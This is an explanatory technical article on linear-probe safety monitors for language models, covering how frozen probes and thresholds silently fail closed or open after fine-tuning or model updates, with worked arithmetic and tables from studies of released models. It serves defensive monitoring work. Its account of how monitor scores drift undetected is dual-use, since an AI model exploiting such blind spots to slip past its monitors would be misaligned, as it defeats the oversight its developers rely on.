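# How reused linear probes fail silently when a model is fine-tuned: score shift, stale thresholds and calibration

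## Linear probes, thresholds and what reuse means

A linear probe is a small classifier that turns the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text into a single score. Developers and outside auditors train probes to detect harmful requests, deceptive answers or personal data. They then choose a threshold, and the system flags every input whose score reaches it. Developers often fine-tune or compress the model or release a successor, and the team that runs the probe may keep using the old probe and threshold. The probe can still rank harmful inputs above benign ones even when all its scores have shifted. The threshold then flags many more benign inputs than before, or lets more harmful ones through, and a test that measures only the ranking does not detect either problem.

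### From activations to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, and these vectors are called activations or hidden states. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Although nobody assigned meanings to these numbers, certain directions in the space of activations line up with properties of the text, and a linear classifier can find such a direction from labelled examples.

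To train a probe, a researcher picks a layer, runs labelled prompts through the model, records the activations at that layer and reduces them to one vector per prompt. The reduction method varies. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, takes the activation at the prompt's final token, while Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages over the last eight tokens. Averaging over the whole prompt is also common, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that it works worse on long inputs, because thousands of harmless tokens dilute the signal from a short harmful passage.

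Next comes standardisation. Some of the 4,096 coordinates have much larger values than others, and without a correction they would dominate. So the researcher computes the mean and the standard deviation of each coordinate over the training prompts and rescales every activation h, coordinate by coordinate:

z = (h − mean) / standard deviation

The probe's score is then

s = w·z + b

where w is a vector with one weight per coordinate, b is a single number (the offset), and the dot means: multiply matching coordinates and add up the results. Logistic regression, the usual training method, searches for the w and b that give harmful training prompts high scores and benign ones low scores, with a penalty on large weights.

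A made-up example with two coordinates instead of 4,096 shows the arithmetic. Let the activation be (3, 10), the means (2, 12) and the standard deviations (0.5, 4). Then z is (2, −0.5). With weights w = (1.2, 0.4) and an offset of −1, the score is 2.4 − 0.2 − 1 = 1.2. Only movement along w changes the score, so if z moves at right angles to w, the score stays the same however far z moves.

The amount of labelled data needed depends on the task. Tsatsos uses 450 prompts, while Cunningham and colleagues use about 70,000. The largest study of frozen thresholds is Shire and Kim's *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026). They set aside 4,000 prompts for each probe, half of them harmful. They fitted the probe on 3,200 and used the other 800 to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty. They made both choices using only the old model, so the layer,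 too, was chosen for a model that may no longer be running.

### Setting the threshold

A score of 1.2 leads to no action until someone sets a threshold, T. Teams commonly choose T by deciding what rate of false alarms they will accept, such as 1% of benign prompts. The team scores 1,000 benign prompts that the probe did not train on, sorts the scores and puts T near the tenth-highest, so that about ten of the prompts reach it. This method uses no harmful prompts, but some teams include them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) chooses the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of false alarms and missed harmful prompts on a validation set, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily.

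A threshold that rests on ten prompts is noisy. If a team repeatedly set the threshold on fresh samples of 1,000 prompts, the true false-positive rate would fall between roughly 0.7% and 1.3% about two times in three. A small change in the false-positive rate after an update may therefore be due only to chance in the original sample. Shire and Kim deal with this noise by reshuffling their benign prompts 1,000 times, setting T anew in each shuffle and averaging the results. In the second phase of their study, they also set T on 5,000 prompts, near the fiftieth-highest score.

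The table gives invented counts for a day's traffic of 10,000 prompts.

| | Score reaches T (flagged) | Score below T (passed) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Benign | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful prompts that score below the threshold, here 30%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the probe flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of harmful prompts in the traffic. It is also 1% here, but only by coincidence, since the team chose the false-positive rate and the users determine the base rate. Even at these rates, more than half of the 169 flagged prompts are benign.

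### Ranking, operating point and probability

The usual summary of a probe's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. The traffic in the table contains 990,000 pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt, and an AUROC of 0.97 would mean that the harmful prompt scores higher in 97% of them. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks prompts, so it doesn't depend on a threshold.

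How well a probe works in deployment depends on its operating point, meaning the false-positive and true-positive rates at the threshold in use. Ranking limits how good the operating point can be but does not determine it. Even before any update, a probe can rank prompts well and still miss most of the harmful ones. On Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset, Shire and Kim's probes had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.92 on the models they were trained for, but caught only 37% to 42% of harmful prompts at the 1% threshold. On WildGuardMix, another public safety dataset, they had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 and caught 70% to 83%.

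AUROC is the mean true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1%, where a guardrail has to work, gets only a hundredth of the weight. Cunningham and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates, so they use a version that puts the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale and covers only 0.1% to 10%.

Probability calibration is a separate matter. Logistic regression also converts the score s into a probability using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the score of 1.2 from the example becomes 0.77. The probe has good probability calibration if about 77% of the prompts given a probability of 0.77 are harmful, and likewise for every other probability. Researchers often summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error. They group prompts by predicted probability, compare each group's average probability with the share of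 its prompts that are harmful, and average the gaps.

A probe can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. If every score and the threshold T double, each prompt keeps its rank and the probe flags the same prompts, but a probability of 0.77 becomes 0.92, so probabilities that were right before are now wrong. Lowering T alone leaves AUROC and the probabilities unchanged but increases false alarms.

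"Calibrated" has two senses in this literature. Shire and Kim call a guardrail calibrated when its threshold gives the intended error rates, and they say they do not mean probability calibration. Duan records the expected calibration error, which concerns probabilities. It is safer to call a threshold on or off target and keep "calibration" for probabilities. Duan also records recall (the true-positive rate) at a 1% false-positive rate. This measure assumes a cut-off that gives 1% on the scores at hand, whereas a frozen threshold may give a quite different false-positive rate after the model is updated.

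### What an update changes and what stays frozen

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. In full fine-tuning, every weight in the model may change. Many teams use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix θ₀, the adapted layer computes, in the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant of the method,

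y = θ₀x + θ_B θ_A x

with θ_A and θ_B as two thin matrices. For a square matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and a rank of 16 (the width of the thin matrices), LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training usually starts with θ_B at zero, so at first the adapter contributes nothing. Shire and Kim confirmed this on their own adapters, which at step zero reproduced the original activations bit for bit. Whatever movement a probe's scores show later is therefore the work of the training. When training ends, engineers can add the product θ_B θ_A to the original matrix and run the model as if it had never had an adapter.

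Other updates differ in how far they reach:

- Instruction tuning turns a base model, which merely continues text, into a chat model that follows requests. Developers do it with example conversations and often with further training on human preferences.
- Distillation trains a model on the output of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the distilled models in Tsatsos's study by fine-tuning existing models on 800,000 samples that it had curated with its reasoning model R1.
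- Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory and involves no new training data. QLoRA combines the two ideas and trains a LoRA adapter on top of a quantised model.
- A version update replaces a released model with the next release, and it can change more than weights. The step from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B also altered the way the model encodes word positions and raised the maximum input from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. The chat version gained a default block of system text in front of the user's message, so even an identical request reaches the model in a different wrapping.

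A probe can be reused only if the two models' activation vectors have the same length. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Google's Gemma-2 to Gemma-3 because the lengths differ.

A frozen probe keeps its weights w, its offset b, its layer, and the means and standard deviations from the old model. A frozen threshold keeps the old T. Only the activation h is new. Standardisation centred the training prompts at zero in each coordinate on the old model, but it may not do so on the updated model. If an update raises the first activation in the two-coordinate example from 3 to 3.25, the score for the same prompt rises from 1.2 to 1.8, even though the probe and threshold haven't changed. Researchers usually compare a frozen probe with a refit probe, which they train on the updated model with labels.

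Reusing a probe assumes that the successor model keeps the old model's internal representation of harmfulness closely enough for the probe to still separate harmful from harmless prompts. Tsatsos calls this the preserved-representation assumption. Reusing the probe's threshold also assumes that the highest-scoring benign prompts keep roughly the same absolute scores. A study can confirm the first assumption without testing the second.

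### Why teams reuse probes, and why the failure is silent

Probes appeal to deployers because they require almost no extra computation. The model already produces the activations, so the probe adds only one multiplication. Cunningham and colleagues give an illustrative figure of 0.1% of the main model's computation, while using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to running costs. Google DeepMind has already put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini.

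Reusing a probe also saves maintenance work. Tsatsos notes that a new probe for each successor model requires collecting labelled prompts, extracting the successor's activations and fitting again. Labelling takes the most effort, but reuse saves less of it when the probe judges requests. A request for help with a weapon is as harmful after the update as before, so a team that stored its labelled prompts can run them through the new model. Labels that describe the model's own conduct, such as whether an answer was deceptive, have to be collected again because the updated model gives different answers. In the setting that Shire and Kim study, the deployer also does not schedule the new model's release. They assume that the model is replaced while the probe and threshold stay fixed, and they make no claim about any particular deployed system, so it remains unclear how common the practice is.

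When a reused threshold goes wrong, the probe raises no error. It still returns a score for every prompt, and the scores look no more unusual than before. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed in *Failing Loudly* that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently" when their inputs change, whereas well-designed software would send out warnings. A reused probe fails in a similar way, although here the model has changed and the inputs may be the same.

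Shire and Kim classify failures by the change in the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold. The guardrail fails closed if the rate at least doubles, and fails open if it drops to half or less. With the traffic in the table, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% would produce 99 extra flags a day, which reviewers might notice or might mistake for a wave of attacks. Failing open is harder to notice, because a harmful prompt that scores below the threshold looks in the logs like any other prompt that passed. Checking the flagged prompts by hand does not help, because the missed prompts were never flagged.

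To measure the misses, a team needs labeled harmful prompts, and harmful prompts are rare in real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues assume, for their cost estimates, that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of traffic. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, a team would have to read more than three million prompts to find the roughly 320 harmful examples needed to estimate a true-positive rate of 70% to within five percentage points. Benign prompts are plentiful, and the deployer in Shire and Kim's setting still has the ones originally used to set the threshold.

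## How a probe can keep its ranking and lose its threshold

Suppose a team fine-tunes its model and runs the same prompts through the old and new versions, scoring them with the same probe. In the simplest case, each prompt's new score is g(s), where s is its old score and g is a strictly increasing function, such as adding 1 or multiplying by 0.7. Because g keeps the prompts in the same order, AUROC stays exactly the same, but the error rates at a frozen threshold can change a great deal.

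### Why AUROC stays the same

AUROC is the share of harmful–benign pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher, with a tie counting as half a pair. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that g cannot change it. If the harmful prompt in a pair scores a and the benign prompt scores b, then g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b, and g(a) = g(b) exactly when a = b, because g is strictly increasing. Every pair therefore counts the same before and after the update, so AUROC does not change.

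The proof fails if g is increasing but not strictly increasing, because g can then give different scores the same value. For example, if software rounds probabilities to two decimals, every prompt above 0.995 gets 1.00. Pairs among those prompts then count ½ regardless of which prompt had the higher score before rounding, so AUROC can change even though the probe hasn't.

A similar argument covers the whole ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. With g⁻¹ for the function that undoes g,

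g(s) ≥ T exactly when s ≥ g⁻¹(T)

Keeping T after the update thus has the same effect as keeping the old model and moving its threshold from T to g⁻¹(T). The curve doesn't change, but the operating point moves along it. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) therefore describes the curve and its area as measures of "potential" predictive ability. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) objects to AUROC for the same reason in the case of medical classifiers, where decisions also depend on absolute scores.

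### What a shift does to the error rates

An example with normal distributions shows how large the effect can be. Let benign prompts have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and let harmful prompts have scores distributed as N(3.29, 1). A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of benign prompts. It misses a share Φ(2.326 − 3.29) of harmful ones, where Φ(x) is the share of N(0, 1) that lies below x, and this comes to 16.8%. For AUROC there is a closed formula, which the medical review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives as

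AUROC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

with μ₁ and σ₁ as the mean and standard deviation of the harmful scores and μ₀ and σ₀ as those of the benign scores. Here it gives Φ(3.29/√2) = 0.99.

If an update adds the same amount to every score, both means move together, so neither their difference nor AUROC changes. The error rates do change:

| Shift of every score | Equivalent threshold on the old scores | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | AUROC |
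|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.326 | 0.04% | 51.4% | 0.99 |
| −0.5 | 2.826 | 0.24% | 32.1% | 0.99 |
| 0 | 2.326 | 1% | 16.8% | 0.99 |
| +0.5 | 1.826 | 3.4% | 7.2% | 0.99 |
| +1 | 1.326 | 9.2% | 2.5% | 0.99 |

With 9,900 benign and 100 harmful prompts a day, a shift of +1 raises false alarms from 99 to about 915. A shift of −1 cuts them to about four but lets 51 harmful prompts through instead of 17. A team that watched only the number of flags might mistake the second change for an improvement.

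Much smaller shifts are enough to count as a failure. The threshold lies far out in the tail of the benign scores, where the number of prompts falls off steeply, so a shift of only +0.27 doubles the false-positive rate and a shift of −0.25 halves it. Shire and Kim say that a guardrail fails closed at the first point and open at the second. For a threshold set at a 5% false-positive rate instead of 1%, the rate doubles at +0.36, because the tail is less steep there.

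### From a shift in activations to a shift in scores

If the update adds some amount to each coordinate of the activation h, the standardised activation z changes by a vector d, whose entries are those amounts divided by the old standard deviations. The frozen probe's score s = w·z + b then becomes

s′ = w·(z + d) + b = s + w·d

In the previous section's two-coordinate example, d is (0.5, 0) and w·d is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, which explains the rise from 1.2 to 1.8.

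The product w·d equals the length of w times the length of d times the cosine of the angle between them. Shire and Kim measured the length of d and this cosine when they trained LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B v0.1. After 25 training steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the mean activation of benign prompts had shifted by a vector of length 28.9. That is typically 0.45 standard deviations in each of the 4,096 coordinates, so the adapter had clearly changed the model's internal state. But the cosine with the probe's direction was −0.001, and the movement along that direction was about −0.04. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, the shift had length 51.2 and cosine 0.041, a movement of about 2.1. The safety shift was less than twice as long as the Alpaca shift but moved benign prompts about fifty times as far along the probe's direction.

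A cosine of 0.041 corresponds to an angle of nearly 88 degrees, so the safety shift is nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction. It changes the probe's scores enough to matter only because it is so long. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so a random shift of the same length would typically move benign prompts by about 0.6 along the probe's direction, up or down.

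Shire and Kim also used the formula in reverse, to choose a fixed vector that would move every frozen score by a set multiple of the benign scores' standard deviation. They added this vector to every activation of the updated models. AUROC did not change, as follows from the proof, so a check based on AUROC never detected the shift, however large they made it.

### Changes in activation norm

An update can also make activations longer or shorter. The length of an activation vector is called its norm, and the architecture of current language models leaves it fairly free to drift. In the usual design, each block of the model rescales its input to a standard size before using it and then adds its output to the unscaled vector:

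new h = h + F(Norm(h))

Doubling h does not change Norm(h). *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes that magnitude has little effect on the model's forward computation. It still has some effect, because a block's output counts for less when it is added to a longer vector. A probe, however, reads h before normalisation, and its frozen standardisation does not adapt when the norm of h changes.

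To see the effect, write the probe's score in terms of h itself. With m for the old means and σ for the old standard deviations, the score is the sum of wᵢhᵢ/σᵢ over all coordinates, plus a constant

s₀ = b − (sum of wᵢmᵢ/σᵢ)

This constant is the score that the probe would give to an activation of all zeros. If the update multiplies every activation by k, the sum grows by the factor k and the constant stays, so

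s′ = s₀ + k(s − s₀)

In the two-coordinate example, with means (2, 12), standard deviations (0.5, 4) and an offset of −1, s₀ = −4.8 − 1.2 − 1 = −7. Shrinking the activation (3, 10) by a tenth lowers its score from 1.2 to −7 + 0.9 × (1.2 + 7) = 0.38.

A k below 1 pulls every score towards s₀, so which error rate rises depends on whether s₀ is below or above the threshold. With the same normal distributions as before and k = 0.7, setting s₀ to 0 lowers the mean harmful score to 2.30, just below the threshold. The false-negative rate rises from 16.8% to 51.3%, and false positives almost vanish. Setting s₀ to 4 instead raises both means, so the false-positive rate rises to 5.4% and the false-negative rate falls to 4.6%. If s₀ equals the threshold, no decision changes. A k above 1 pushes scores away from s₀, which reverses these changes in the error rates. AUROC stays at 0.99 in every case because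 multiplying by a positive number preserves the order of the scores.

No real prompt has an activation of all zeros, so nothing in the probe's training fixes s₀ at a sensible value. A team can compute it from the stored probe, without running a single prompt, and then knows which way a given change in norm would push the threshold. Whether norms change enough to matter is less clear, because the measurements differ:

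- *Hadamard Adapter* (2024) reports that the norm of a pre-trained language model's self-attention outputs rose from about 60 to about 100 on average over eight language-understanding tasks. Self-attention is one component of a block, and the outputs in question are not the full vectors that a probe normally reads.
- In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), which studies a reward model (a model that grades answers) built on Llama-3.1-8B, the norm hardly changed. It averaged 146.4 for harmful and 146.7 for sound answers before further fine-tuning and between 145.5 and 145.7 after it, in each of three fine-tunes.
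- In a Hugging Face discussion, a Google researcher told a user that instruction-tuned models generally have higher activation norms than their base models, without giving figures.

The reward model shows why the norm is an unreliable check. It computes a grade from its final activation with a single weight vector, much as a probe does. Before fine-tuning, the mean activation for sound answers had a cosine of 0.209 with that vector. Afterwards the cosine was close to zero, although the norm had changed by less than 1%. A change in the activations' direction can therefore change a linear classifier's score even when their length stays almost the same.

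A few coordinates with very large values can also dominate the norm. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that these values largely kept their size and position when developers turned the Llama 2 and Mistral base models into chat models, except in the larger Mixtral model. The norm can therefore change little even when thousands of smaller coordinates have changed, and the probe may give most of its weight to those smaller coordinates.

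No published study appears to have linked a measured change in activation norm to a frozen probe's error rates. The nearest evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, dictionaries that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. A Google researcher attributed the excess features that a base model's dictionary activates on the instruction-tuned version to the higher norm of that version's activations. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found that dictionaries carried over well on two models but failed on activations with unusually large norms. These activations made up less than 1% of the total but caused errors elsewhere. A probe that averages over a prompt's tokens could have the same weakness if it included such a token, but nobody seems to have measured this.

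### When a new threshold helps

Shifting all scores equally and rescaling them are both straight-line maps, and a straight-line map fitted to benign scores accounts for most of the changes that Shire and Kim measured in released updates. Replacing T with g(T) repairs the threshold. The team doesn't need to know g, because g(T) is the threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts on the updated model. In the example with a shift of −1, the new threshold is 1.326, and both error rates return to their old values.

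An update can also harm a probe in ways that changing the threshold cannot fix. The next table shows several changes to the same two distributions, with the threshold moved to bring the false-positive rate back to 1%.

| Change | AUROC | False positives at the frozen threshold | False negatives at the frozen threshold | False negatives after re-setting to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 1% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
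| All scores move by −1 | 0.990 | 0.04% | 51.4% | 16.8% |
| Benign spread grows to 1.3, harmful spread shrinks to 0.56 | 0.990 | 3.7% | 4.3% | 31.8% |
| 2% of benign prompts now score like harmful ones | 0.980 | 2.6% | 16.8% | 52.0% |
| Only harmful scores move, by −1 | 0.947 | 1% | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| Only harmful scores move, by −1.79 | 0.856 | 1% | 79.6% | 79.6% |

In the two rows where benign scores spread out or a few benign prompts jump upward, the probe loses separation in the tail. AUROC hardly changes because it averages over all pairs of benign and harmful prompts, and few of those pairs include the highest-scoring benign prompts. But those prompts determine the threshold for a 1% false positive rate. If one benign prompt in fifty, say those about chemistry or medicine, starts to score like a harmful one, the threshold must rise into the middle of the harmful scores to keep false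 positives at 1%, and the probe then misses more than half of the harmful prompts.

For normal distributions with unequal spreads, *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives the detection rate at any chosen false-positive rate t:

true-positive rate = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁ + (σ₀/σ₁) Φ⁻¹(t) )

At t = 1%, Φ⁻¹(t) is −2.326, so any growth in the benign spread relative to the harmful spread is multiplied by more than two. AUROC depends on the two spreads symmetrically, and an increase in one can offset a decrease in the other, as in the table.

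Shire and Kim found a moderate tail loss after Mistral turned its 7B base model into a chat model. Their frozen probe's AUROC on the Aegis 2.0 dataset fell by only 0.0058, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 39.6% to 35.1%, even with the threshold re-set to a 1% false positive rate on the new model. On WildGuardMix, the share fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. The comparison is slightly rough because the before and after figures average over different random splits of the benign prompts. In their other seven tests of the same phase, detection after re-setting the threshold stayed close to its old level or rose.

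In the last two rows of the table, the probe generally ranks worse. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on diagnosing and adjusting proxy estimates, concludes from the invariance proof that a strictly increasing map cannot repair AUROC, because it cannot change AUROC at all, and that a different score is needed. For a probe, this means changing its weights or inputs.

A shift in scores can make a probe miss many more harmful prompts while lowering its AUROC too little to set off an alarm. Under a rule that Shire and Kim built from Duan's criteria, a probe is stale if its AUROC falls by 0.05 or more, or below 0.70. When only the harmful prompts' scores shift, by −1, AUROC falls by 0.043 and the rule does not flag the probe, even though it now misses 51.4% of harmful prompts instead of 16.8%. A check on benign prompts would not detect the problem either, because the false-positive rate is still exactly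 1%.

Fine-tuning may move activations further on some prompts than on others. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that fine-tuning moved activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts from the fine-tune's domain as on neutral prompts. A fine-tune on medical conversations might therefore shift benign medical questions a long way and leave most other traffic in place. The shift would then not be the same for all prompts, although how much it hurts the probe again depends on its direction.

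Several kinds of damage can also occur together. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) examines models whose safety training attackers had compromised by fine-tuning them on a few examples. In one test, a probe was fitted to the clean version of Llama-3.1-8B, frozen, and applied to the compromised versions at four depths and for three attack runs. AUROC lay between 0.824 and 0.942. Accuracy at the frozen threshold fell as low as 50%, the same as guessing when there are equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. Resetting the threshold on 100 benign prompts, with a target of 5% false positives, moved the accuracy range from 50.0–84.8% to 59.5–85.0%. A modest gain is expected because, with normal distributions of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.824 allows an accuracy of only about 66% at 5% false positives, wherever the scores lie.

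Accuracy can also make a threshold repair look better than it is. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studies probes that predict whether a video-language model has processed enough of a video to answer a question. The data changed, including the share of positive cases, while the model stayed the same. On seven test sets, the old threshold was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one, and refitting it on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the gap. But even the best possible threshold was at most 2.8 points more accurate than always answering "not ready".

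### Varshney's test of translation and attenuation

The cleanest experiment on the difference between a threshold that only needs moving and a damaged ranking uses artificial scores. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) studied quantisation, which can shift all scores because some methods add a fixed offset to each coordinate. He generated 1,200 examples with 64 coordinates each, disturbed them in known ways and recorded how a frozen probe performed. Translation adds the same amount to every score. Attenuation shrinks the activations along one direction that carries the signal but leaves the noise in the other directions unchanged, whereas a change of norm shrinks signal and noise alike.

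| Disturbance | AUROC | Accuracy, frozen threshold | Accuracy, refitted threshold | Slope of new scores on old | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 73.5% | 71.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Large translation | 0.804 | 55.0% | 71.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attenuation to 0.6 | 0.759 | 67.5% | 68.5% | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Attenuation to 0.3 | 0.670 | 57.9% | 63.5% | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Translation with attenuation to 0.6 | 0.759 | 64.8% | 68.5% | 0.69 | 0.95 |

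Under the large translation, AUROC did not change, but accuracy fell nearly to chance. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. The translation explains little of the remaining 9%, since refitting also lowered accuracy by 1.6 points when the scores had not changed. Under attenuation, refitting recovered only 17% of the loss in the milder case and 37% in the severe one, measured against a probe retrained on the disturbed data.

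To tell these cases apart, Varshney recommends running the same prompts through both models and fitting a straight line that predicts the new scores from the old ones, which needs no labels. A translation gives a slope of 1, and attenuation gives a lower slope. A change of norm can also lower the slope. Multiplying every activation by 0.7 would give a slope of 0.7, almost the same as the 0.69 in the table, but in that case a new threshold would fully repair the probe. R², the share of the variation in the new scores that the line explains, is exactly 1 for the change of norm and 0.95 for the attenuation. Even a high R² over all prompts does not rule out a tail loss, because the few benign prompts near the threshold have little influence on the fit.

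Varshney constructed the disturbances himself, so his test shows what each statistic can detect but not how often real updates cause either kind of damage. Elsewhere in the paper, he measured a real model to examine the common argument that probes and similar tools can be reused because the direction for harmfulness points the same way before and after a change. He estimated this direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by subtracting the mean activation of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones, and compared the full-precision model with simulated quantised versions. The cosine between the full-precision and quantised directions was 0.9999 at eight bits and 0.9647 at four bits.

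Even 0.9647 looks high, but two estimates from separate halves of the data, both within the four-bit model, had an average cosine of 0.9803. The four-bit direction had therefore turned by more than sampling noise explains. For idealised data, Varshney gives the cosine to expect from noise alone as roughly

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/D

where n is the number of prompts per class, D the number of coordinates and ρ the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation per coordinate. A published cosine means little unless the reader also knows these quantities.

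More basically, comparing directions can miss a score shift that makes a frozen threshold stale. If the update adds the same vector d to harmful and harmless activations, d cancels when one class mean is subtracted from the other. The estimated direction stays the same, so its cosine with the original is 1 regardless of the size of the score shift, w·d.

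## What happened to frozen thresholds across released models

Varshney built his disturbances by hand. The main evidence on updates that developers actually released comes from Shire and Kim, who froze linear probes and thresholds on one model and applied them to its public successor. They tested 16 updates, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 tests. With a target of 1% false positives, the frozen threshold failed closed in ten tests, failed open in one and kept the false positive rate within a factor of two of the target in seven. The probes' AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

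### Sixteen updates in two phases

The first phase has seven updates. Six replace a base model with its chat version: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B v0.1. The seventh replaces the Llama-3-8B base model with the Llama-3.1-8B base model. Shire and Kim trained probes on the Aegis 2.0 dataset for all seven updates and repeated the tests on WildGuardMix for the Mistral and Llama-3 chat updates, which makes nine tests.

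In the second phase, Shire and Kim tested nine updates, all on WildGuardMix. Four are new versions of chat models, such as the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2. The other five are training steps within two chat models, OLMo-2 and Tulu 3, which is built on Llama-3.1-8B. These steps can be tested separately because Ai2, the research institute that makes both models, releases intermediate checkpoints. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first trains the model on example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and a last step produces the final release. Shire and Kim tested all three steps for OLMo-2 and the last two for Tulu 3.

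The phases also differ in the probe's input. In the first phase, both models receive the prompt as bare text, and the probe averages activations over all its tokens. In the second, each chat model receives the prompt inside its own chat template, the fixed markers and system text that developers put around a user's message. The probe averages only over the tokens of the user's message. OLMo-2's base model has no chat template and receives bare text.

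For each old model, the researchers split the 4,000 training prompts five ways and fitted a probe on each split. They tried eight penalty strengths at every second layer and kept the layer and penalty strength with the highest average AUROC on the held-out prompts. The selected layers ranged from 12 to 18.

### Measuring the change in false positives

In the first phase, Shire and Kim set the threshold on 1,000 benign prompts and test it on 2,000 others. In the second phase, they set it on 5,000 and test it on 6,000. They divide the share of test prompts that reach the threshold on the updated model by the share that reach it on the old model. They then average this ratio over the five probes and over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts into the two groups.

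Dividing by the old rate removes much of the luck in setting T. If an unusual sample of prompts gives a threshold that already flags 1.3% on the old model, they compare the updated model's rate with 1.3% rather than 1%. They also report the range that holds the middle 95% of the reassignments. This range reflects chance in which of the available prompts are used to set the threshold, but a different pool of benign prompts could add further variation.

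In the table, detection means the true-positive rate at the frozen 1% threshold.

| Update | Dataset | False-positive ratio at 1% (95% range) | Result at 1% | False-positive ratio at 5% | Detection | AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First phase** | | | | | | |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 17.38 (10.20–32.88) | closed | 5.17 | 39.6% → 79.1% | −0.006 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | WildGuardMix | 9.52 (6.03–16.58) | closed | 3.48 | 71.3% → 89.4% | −0.004 |
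| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 6.78 (4.44–11.49) | closed | 2.96 | 41.3% → 68.1% | +0.001 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 2.40 (1.96–3.13) | closed | 1.78 | 42.0% → 54.1% | +0.005 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to chat | WildGuardMix | 2.08 (1.70–2.63) | closed | 1.56 | 69.6% → 79.8% | +0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 2.15 (1.83–2.65) | closed | 1.83 | 41.1% → 53.5% | +0.004 |
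| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 1.58 (1.34–1.95) | within | 1.23 | 37.1% → 42.7% | +0.004 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to chat | Aegis 2.0 | 3.15 (2.39–4.75) | closed | 2.11 | 38.0% → 57.0% | +0.004 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | Aegis 2.0 | 3.22 (2.46–4.71) | closed | 1.80 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.000 |
| **Second phase** | | | | | | |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.06 (0.03–0.09) | open | 0.11 | 73.8% → 36.5% | −0.004 |
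| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.25 (1.98–2.62) | closed | 1.64 | 77.3% → 83.9% | −0.001 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | WildGuardMix | 1.03 (0.90–1.19) | within | 0.70 | 74.3% → 69.7% | −0.004 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | WildGuardMix | 1.17 (1.09–1.27) | within | 1.18 | 73.2% → 74.1% | −0.001 |
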